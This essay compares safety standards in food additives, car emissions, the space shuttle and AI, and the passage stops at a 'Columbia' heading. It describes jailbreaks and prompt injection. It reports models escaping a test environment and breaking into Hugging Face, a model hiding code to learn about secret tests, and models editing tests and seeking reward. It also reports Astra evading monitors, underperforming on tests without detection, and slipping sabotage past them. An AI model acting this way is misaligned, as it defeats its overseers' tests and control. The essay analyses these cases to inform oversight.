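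But the old limit of 0.05 parts per million wasn't necessarily right, because it reflected what chemists could measure in the 1950s, not how much of a substance was harmful. Some of the new discoveries were also dangerous. Aflatoxins, the poisons in mouldy peanuts, probably cause liver cancer in people.

### How regulators tried to escape the ban

The FDA looked for ways to avoid bans it thought pointless. It decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "additives", because they served no purpose in the food. When chemists found a carcinogenic impurity in a dye called Green No. 5, the FDA approved the dye because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in test animals. An appeals court upheld that decision in 1984. Merrill reports that by 1988 the FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

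In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it acknowledged that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to a user as at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed authority to exempt any additive with a risk below one in a million.

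The FDA had a good case that these risks were tiny for each user, but the total harm also depends on how many people use the dyes. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes throughout their lives, the estimates imply at most about 27 cancers from the red dye and almost certainly none from the orange. An additive right at the one-in-a-million limit could have caused 240 cancers, and a hundred such additives could have caused 24,000. A regulator that raises the limit from zero to a small number has to consider how many products will reach it.

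After the campaign group Public Citizen sued, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a legal term that meant more than causing cancer in laboratory animals, so the dyes might not fall under the ban. Merrill notes that the Justice Department had reportedly insisted that the FDA withdraw its earlier acknowledgement. After first trying to relax the standard, the FDA was now trying to reinterpret the result.

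The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, and they ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". They also saw that the ban could make people less safe. A company that couldn't use a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. But Congress had written an absolute rule, and the judges thought it was up to Congress to change it.

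In a similar case with higher stakes, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 1988 that four pesticides it had allowed in processed foods were carcinogenic. It kept them on the market because it considered the risk negligible. According to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, that generally meant an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less. The Ninth Circuit overruled the EPA in 1992.

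The Supreme Court let that ruling stand. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides might now be banned, and that William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, had warned that more harmful ones could replace them. The law also allowed a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food if the residue was no more concentrated than the legal limit for the raw crop, so a more dangerous pesticide could be legal while a less dangerous one was not.

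### What replaced the ban, and where it survives

In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the new law set one standard for raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The law allowed slightly higher residues where a pesticide prevented a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply.

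The new standard no longer required zero, but it was stricter in other ways. According to the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency now had to count exposure from drinking water and from other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The law also gave special protection to infants and children. Congress had replaced a ban based on where a residue turned up with a standard based more on how much harm it could do.

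The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, "as a matter of law", because it had caused cancer in male rats at high doses. The FDA said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, and that the available evidence did not support claims that it endangers people. Food companies have until January 2027 to change their recipes, and drug companies until January 2028.

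The FDA has also applied the clause to three solvents used to make colour additives, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*. One of them is methylene chloride, which the FDA declined to ban from use in decaffeinating coffee in 1985. It argued that the risk was trivial, much as it later did for the two dyes.

A ban on Red No. 3 may prevent no cancers, but the public loses little because people can do without one red food dye. Losing dozens of pesticides could have mattered much more and might have led farmers to use worse ones. The case for keeping an absolute standard therefore depends heavily on what people would have to give up and what they would use instead.

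### Can anyone build an AI system that resists every attack?

AI developers have a similar problem with deliberate attacks. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user wants.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is one that works for many different harmful requests. But some systems had become much harder to break. The time experts needed to overcome the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six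 months apart. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, although it compares only two models in one field.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. It compared the problem with an older attack on databases, which programmers can block by separating commands from data. Current language models take in both as a single stream of text and have no dependable way to keep them apart. OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". In November, Anthropic had reported that about 1% of attacks still succeeded in its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a web-browsing assistant, and said this remained a meaningful risk.

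These statements are good evidence that complete protection is impossible with current methods. They don't prove it is impossible in principle, because the Centre's argument is about how current language models work, and somebody might design a system that keeps instructions and data separate. The Centre's view deserves more weight than the developers' because the Centre doesn't sell models.

### From "unbreakable" to "costly to break"

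If no current system can resist every attack, a criterion of perfect resistance can't help anyone choose between systems. A more useful criterion would require that a system take a lot of effort to break and that a successful attack do limited harm. Safe makers have long accepted the first requirement. One common American rating means a safe's door held out against experts with tools for 30 minutes. The rating is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes, but much less useful to one without an alarm.

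The same is true of the seven hours in the Institute's test. If an attacker spends seven hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the effort comes to about 25 seconds per person. The new criterion therefore has to cover both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. Developers also need to repeat the measurement, because attackers can get better tools, including AI.

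A low attack success rate may not protect people either. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting what the system can do may help more, for example by restricting an AI assistant's ability to send money.

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Most it can lose per attack | Greatest total loss |
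|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attacks succeed, payments up to £5,000 | 10 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| 0.1% of attacks succeed, payments up to £5,000 | 1 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| 1% of attacks succeed, payments up to £50 | 10 | £50 | £500 |

Here the lower payment limit helps more than making the model ten times as hard to fool, and it is more dependable. If attackers found a trick that worked every time, the assistant with the £50 limit would lose at most £50,000, while the other two could lose £5 million. The limit has to be outside the model, for example in the bank's payment software, so that an attacker who fools the model can't remove it.

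This approach works less well when a single successful attack could be disastrous. A bank can cap a payment, but a developer can't take back instructions for making a weapon once somebody has copied them. For that kind of harm, the developer would need evidence that the people most likely to misuse the model couldn't get past its safeguards in the time available, or that the model's help would make little difference to them.

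If a standard requiring models to be "unbreakable" is replaced with one requiring them to be "costly to break", the new standard also needs a numerical limit on harm and a result that would count as failure to protect people as well as the old one did. Without these, "costly to break" could describe almost any system. The new standard should be compared with what developers did under the old one. If a developer had been withholding models because they could be broken, the new standard would expose people to more risk, and the developer would have to show that the benefits justified it. If it had been releasing breakable models anyway, an enforced limit on harm could protect people better than a standard it didn't follow.

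### Giving up the use instead of the standard

Laudan's rule doesn't settle what to do when two aims can each be achieved, but not together. A bank may want an AI assistant that reads incoming email and makes payments of any size without human approval. It may also need to be sure that no stranger can use an email to empty a customer's account. If present methods can't provide both, the bank can give up either one, and the fact that it can't have both isn't a reason to give up the customers' protection.

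The National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that if the risk remaining after other precautions is too great for a system, it may not be a good use for a language model. Members of Congress made much the same argument about colour additives in 1960. If manufacturers couldn't make certain bright lipsticks safely, one representative said, "we prefer to do without these particular shades".

The best objection is that the alternative may be worse, as Reilly feared with pesticides. Clerks fall for fraudulent emails too. Suppose they approve 2% of fake invoices and the AI assistant approves 1%. The assistant is better on average, but different clerks fall for different tricks, while every copy of a model may have the same weakness. A criminal who finds one email that works could send it to every branch on the same day. The bank therefore has to compare the worst losses as well as the average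 ones. If it can't limit the losses the assistant could cause in a day, it could still let the assistant read the invoices and prepare the payments, and have a clerk check each one with the supplier before any money leaves the account.

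## What happens when the system is changed instead?

A standard that no existing product meets can also lead engineers to build one that does. Legislators sometimes set such a standard deliberately, to make an industry develop better technology. This is called a technology-forcing standard, and the best-known example is the limit on car exhaust that the US Congress passed in 1970.

### How Congress made carmakers clean up exhaust

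The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress based these cuts on estimates of how clean the air had to be for people's health, without waiting for proof that carmakers could achieve them. Carmakers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that exceeded the limits.

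Carmakers called the deadlines impossible. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop the industry from making cars.

The law allowed a one-year delay if a company had tried in good faith and could show that effective technology wasn't available. Five companies applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, turned them down. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider. The companies had shown that no test car had yet stayed within the limits for the required 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus had relied on a prediction, made by adjusting existing test results for improvements he expected, and the judges thought he hadn't shown that it was reliable.

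The judges also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes, as Rudner recommends in his argument about inductive risk, and thought that wrongly refusing a delay was worse than wrongly granting one. If Ruckelshaus wrongly granted a delay, one year's new cars would be dirtier than necessary, but if he wrongly refused, a large carmaker might have to stop production. The government would then probably relax the limits to save it, and any rival that had spent the money to comply would lose its advantage.

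In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay but set interim limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. To meet them, carmakers fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters. In these, exhaust passes over a thin layer of platinum and palladium, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA also had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel.

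Nitrogen oxides were harder to control, because the converter has to remove oxygen from them while adding it to the other pollutants. Engineers solved this with a "three-way" converter and a sensor that keeps the mixture of air and fuel almost exactly balanced. Volvo sold cars with this system in California from the 1977 model year.

| Pollutant | Limit from the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
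|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 in 1981 |

The carmakers were right that they would have struggled to meet the limits by 1975, but wrong if they meant that nobody could build a car that met them.

### Did the delays weaken the standard or save it?

The 1973 delay probably helped to save the standard. The interim limits were strict enough to put a new technology on the road, and the final limits stayed in the law, so a company that stopped trying to meet them would still face them later. If the government had refused any delay and a big manufacturer had shut down, Congress might well have repealed the limits.

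The later delays are harder to defend. Congress granted one in 1974 during the oil crisis. The EPA granted another in 1975 because it feared that converters would give off harmful amounts of sulphuric acid, though later tests showed the danger was small. In 1977 Congress postponed the limits again and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides. Each postponement gave carmakers more reason to expect the next, and people breathed dirtier air in the meantime.

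Honda had also weakened the case for waiting. In EPA tests in late 1972, its CVCC engine burned fuel cleanly enough to meet the original 1975 limits without a converter. Carmakers could no longer call those limits impossible in general, only impossible for particular companies, models and dates. The tests didn't prove that Detroit could convert its whole range of large cars in two years, or that anyone could meet the nitrogen oxide limit.

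A developer that asks for more time to meet an AI safety standard could offer similar terms by keeping the final threshold and accepting an interim one that requires real changes. A fixed date alone isn't enough, since the car limits had one each time Congress or the EPA moved them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a technology-forcing rule that the company wrote for itself. It required Anthropic to introduce a set of safeguards called ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 includes measures against misuse of the model and measures against theft of its weights. Anthropic activated both on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

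Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who could use the model, classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks. The classifiers are smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous material.

Anthropic's researchers reported early in 2025 that the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Running the classifiers took about 24% more computing power, and the model refused slightly more harmless requests. In a public challenge that February, one entrant still found a universal jailbreak within days. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a newer version that took about 1% more computing power.

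Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, the limit on data transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft. A thief limited to one megabyte per second would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte.

Anthropic credits its policy for much of this work. A model that reached the threshold could not go on sale without the safeguards, so the teams that wanted to release it needed them too. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, and it might have built some of the safeguards anyway. But the plans support its account. They predate the release by seven months and give the policy as the reason for the upgrade.

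Anthropic also relaxed part of the standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, it changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, because employees with legitimate access are among the hardest thieves to stop. But they are also among the more likely people to get hold of the weights, and a change made a week before a release needs a better explanation than one made a year earlier.

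### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's framework had a stricter rule for its highest level, Critical. Development of a model at that level had to halt until the company had specified good enough safeguards. A model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Unlike the Clean Air Act, which set a numerical target, the framework did not describe the safeguards that would end the halt.

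In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Astra wasn't involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced separately that Astra might have reached Critical, and paused some of its work with the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other.

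OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

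It is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. In August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons, but it later attributed the two-week pause to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a third reason from Sam Altman, that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt abilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Having a written rule probably made it easier to stop, but the break-in, an embarrassing accident, may have influenced the decision more.

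On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise run by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

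OpenAI had already restarted its largest run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Wider access for people who defend computer systems was to follow. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this threshold had been theoretical until then.

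On a strict reading, OpenAI may have followed its framework. It did not stop all work on Astra in August, but it had not yet decided that the model was Critical. When it did decide, it announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. However, OpenAI worked out what "good enough" meant while it was preparing the model for release, so nobody outside could compare the result with a standard set in advance.

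### The framework OpenAI is rewriting

On 18 August OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

OpenAI had a good reason to revise the framework. Its monitoring had focused on the work the company thought riskiest and had not covered the model that escaped. Constantin reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. This is independent evidence of a gap, and it supports a stricter standard. OpenAI also released Astra under the old framework rather than waiting for a new one that defined Critical differently.

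The new version of the Preparedness Framework does not appear to be out yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The announcements from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page do not include a new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it describes as an explanation of how it manages risk from training to release. When the new version appears, readers can check whether it still requires a halt at Critical and whether it says which safeguards would end the halt.

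OpenAI must also comply with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, including those under California's Senate Bill 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for Astra or for two releases of GPT-5.6. It alleges at least three violations of the law, each of which could bring a fine of up to $1 million.

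OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The newer document does say that the two together describe the company's practices. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so this doesn't answer that part of the complaint. OpenAI may have made the assessments without publishing them, and no court has ruled on the matter. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the tiers.

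### Passing the test without becoming safer

The catalytic converter made cars cleaner on the road as well as in the laboratory, but some changes improve only the test result. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

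Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but the problem can arise even when nobody intends to cheat. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

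Suppose a developer finds that most of its model's harmful answers name a dangerous chemical, and trains the model never to use those names. The model's score on the safety test improves at once. But if the model now writes "the solvent from step two" and gives the same instructions, its answers are just as useful to a poisoner. Chemical names stop being a good sign of harmful answers once the developer trains the model to avoid them.

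Developers can also fool themselves by testing many variants and choosing the best. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that each give harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, and tests each version on 1,000 requests against a limit of 1%. Each version has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, but there is about a 76% chance that at least one will pass. Like the drug maker that keeps retesting a bad batch, the developer will usually get a product it can sell. If it then tests the chosen version on 1,000 new requests, the chance of passing is again only about 7%.

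In practice, versions differ in their true failure rates, so the version with the best score is usually somewhat better than average. Suppose the true rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 requests, chance adds a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. Only about a third of a version's apparent lead over the average is then real, since 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.44²) is about 0.32. A version that scores 1% probably has a true rate of about 1.7%.

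A larger test reduces this error because luck averages out. It doesn't help with the chemical names, since the model would avoid them however many answers the test included.

### Models that try to please the grader

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever the grader scores highly. A model might learn to be honest because its developers want honesty, or it might learn to work out what the grader scores highly and produce that. As long as the grader rewards honesty, the model behaves the same way in either case.

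Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave a model false beliefs about what its grader wanted and watched whether its behaviour changed. They called a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. These documents never showed an AI system acting on the preference, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. The researchers could have put the preference in the model's instructions, but a capable model might have recognised the trick.

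The first experiments used programming choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. A model that had learned only that the grader liked single quotes might have used them because it assumed that users liked them too. So the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader wanted single quotes and OpenAI's leadership wanted double, and taught another copy the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking.

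The researchers also ran positive controls. They trained three models, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and checked whether the method could identify which. It mostly could, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model rather than the method. They have some evidence for this, since the lean shrank during development as they trained the model on more varied data.

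They then applied the method to four versions saved during one long reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training. Each version needed 36 retrained copies to cover three programming habits, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, regardless of which other authority it was paired with. This increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to all documents.

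Højmark and colleagues next tried the method on honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
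| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column suggests that training had made the model more responsive to whatever it believed the grader rewarded. A developer that saw only the right-hand column, where promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9%, would naturally conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

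The same tendency was stronger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that taught them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one programming habit, one of them shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with two.

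The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so these results don't show that the o3 OpenAI released would behave this way. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method a good deal before it worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in another model would be weak evidence of safety. Still, the 78-point gap in the late version is too large to be due to chance, and differences between the sets of documents can't easily explain why the gap was only 16 points in the early version.

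### How to check that a change worked

Developers can start by keeping some tests out of training. A separate team could keep 1,000 test requests hidden from the engineers and run them once, on the version the developer has already chosen. This guards against memorised answers and versions that pass by luck. The protection weakens if the tests are reused, because engineers who learn the score after each attempt can adjust the model until the hidden score improves too.

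The model must not be able to access the tests either. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

But secret questions don't solve reward-seeking, because a model that has learned what honesty graders usually reward can behave well on an honesty question it has never seen. To learn whether it would behave differently elsewhere, testers have to vary what it believes about the grading, as Højmark and colleagues did, or watch what it does in ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.

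Developers also need new tests after each change, because attackers will look for faults that nobody has repaired yet. Repeating the old tests can show that earlier repairs still work. For Astra, OpenAI repeated every jailbreak found in earlier rounds and used its latest automated attackers to search for new ones. In tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

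OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models the hardest problems from the evaluation where the break-in happened, and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but it isn't proof that the true rate is zero, since a model that attacked in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of making no attacks in 100 runs. OpenAI had also focused on this kind of behaviour when it trained Astra, so different temptations would be a harder test.

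A change can weaken one safeguard while improving scores on others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

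Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that was harder to see, to the extent that the flags depend on the model's reasoning. The test with the tempting targets is more reassuring because it measures what the model did. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for side effects outside the tests it was trying to pass, and for publishing the bad result next to the good ones.

The third precaution is to explain why a change should work, and then test the explanation. Carmakers could explain how platinum helps carbon monoxide turn into carbon dioxide. If they were right, the gas would be dirty before the converter and clean after it, and lead would stop the process. Anyone could check both predictions, and there was no reason for the chemistry to differ between a laboratory and a motorway.

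A developer can test a filter in a similar way, by switching it off. If the filter is the reason the model now passes, harmful answers should return. If the score stays the same, something else caused the improvement, perhaps test questions that leaked into the training data.

The effects of training are harder to explain than those of a filter, because engineers can't point to the part of the model that changed. But they can still make predictions. If training has made a model care about honesty for its own sake, its honesty shouldn't depend much on its beliefs about what the grader wants. The honesty of the late version of o3 depended heavily on those beliefs.

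Researchers can sometimes look inside the model as well. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic that found a pattern of internal activity in Claude Fable 5 representing the grader. When researchers steered the model away from this pattern, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. This is more direct evidence that this representation affected the model's behaviour, including when its written reasoning didn't mention the grader. A developer could measure the grader's influence before and after a safety change, and be suspicious of a better score if that influence had also grown.

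## How does a standard slip without anyone deciding to lower it?

An organisation can abandon a standard without rewriting it. A product breaks the standard slightly and nothing bad happens, so the people in charge accept the same fault next time, and later a slightly worse one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

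### The shuttle's rubber seals

Two booster rockets helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick. The second ring was a backup. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The design therefore allowed for no damage to them.

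Doubts about the booster joints began before the shuttle flew. Thiokol had calculated that pressure inside the booster would close the joints more tightly, but a 1977 test showed that the pressure opened them. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted a redesign, and in January 1979 they called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". NASA later adopted larger rings but kept the basic design.

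In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. Managers didn't discuss the damage at the review that cleared the third flight. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required the joint to survive a single failure, but NASA waived that rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

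Gas damaged two rings on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA treated the difference of 0.005 inches, about 5%, as a safety margin, and recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". The acceptable damage had risen from nothing to 0.090 inches, a figure engineers calculated only after the rings began to burn.

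The next warning came in January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53°F. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and in one of them heat reached the backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It still called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's most senior review. The chart left out temperature and cited the backup ring as a reason for confidence, two years after NASA officially stopped relying on it.

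On a flight that April, the first ring in a joint at the booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup lost 0.032 inches but held. The supposed maximum loss of 0.090 inches had depended on the assumption that the first ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, which barred further shuttle flights until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

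NASA blamed the April failure on a leak test run at too low a pressure. At that pressure, the putty in front of a faulty ring could hold back the air and hide the fault. NASA doubled the test pressure for the nozzle joints, but higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which was meant to protect the rings from hot gas. After NASA raised the pressure for the joints between segments, the share of flights with damage there rose from one in nine to more than half. Engineers at both organisations knew that the test could be causing the damage.

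In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers that the same failure at the joint between two segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a team to find a solution, but its members complained of little support. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the joint was still unrepaired. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

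Challenger's joints were at about 31°F on the morning of the launch. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and their managers had overruled them. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about that advice. The managers who discussed temperature the night before had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at anything from 53°F to 75°F, so they saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, there was a clear one. Rings had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. (That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence somewhat, because people went looking for the pattern after the accident.)

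### Why following the rules didn't help

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. In his account, NASA lowered its standards a little each time "because we got away with it last time".

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose Challenger as an example of an organisation breaking its own rules. She changed her mind when she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedure. Engineers examined the damage after each flight, made a repair or a calculation, and presented it for review.

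Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this procedure didn't stop the standard from slipping. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had little or none, so engineers thought their repairs were working. The worst damage seemed to come from freak conditions, such as record cold. Milder damage became so common that people took it as a sign the joint was behaving as predicted. Senior managers depended on the project's own engineers for their information, so each review mostly confirmed the one below it. NASA also had a schedule to keep. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

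At each of these reviews, the participants decided only whether the latest O-ring damage was close enough to earlier damage to allow one more flight, so nobody had to decide whether burned O-rings were acceptable in general. Each approval widened the range of earlier damage that the next review used for comparison.

NASA didn't fully understand how the joint sealed, yet it kept relying on its prediction after the prediction had failed. Engineers do sometimes learn from experience that a part is tougher than they thought, and a later test did show that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. But the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that the leak test explained the nozzle failure, and that the other joints already had the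 stronger test.

### Columbia

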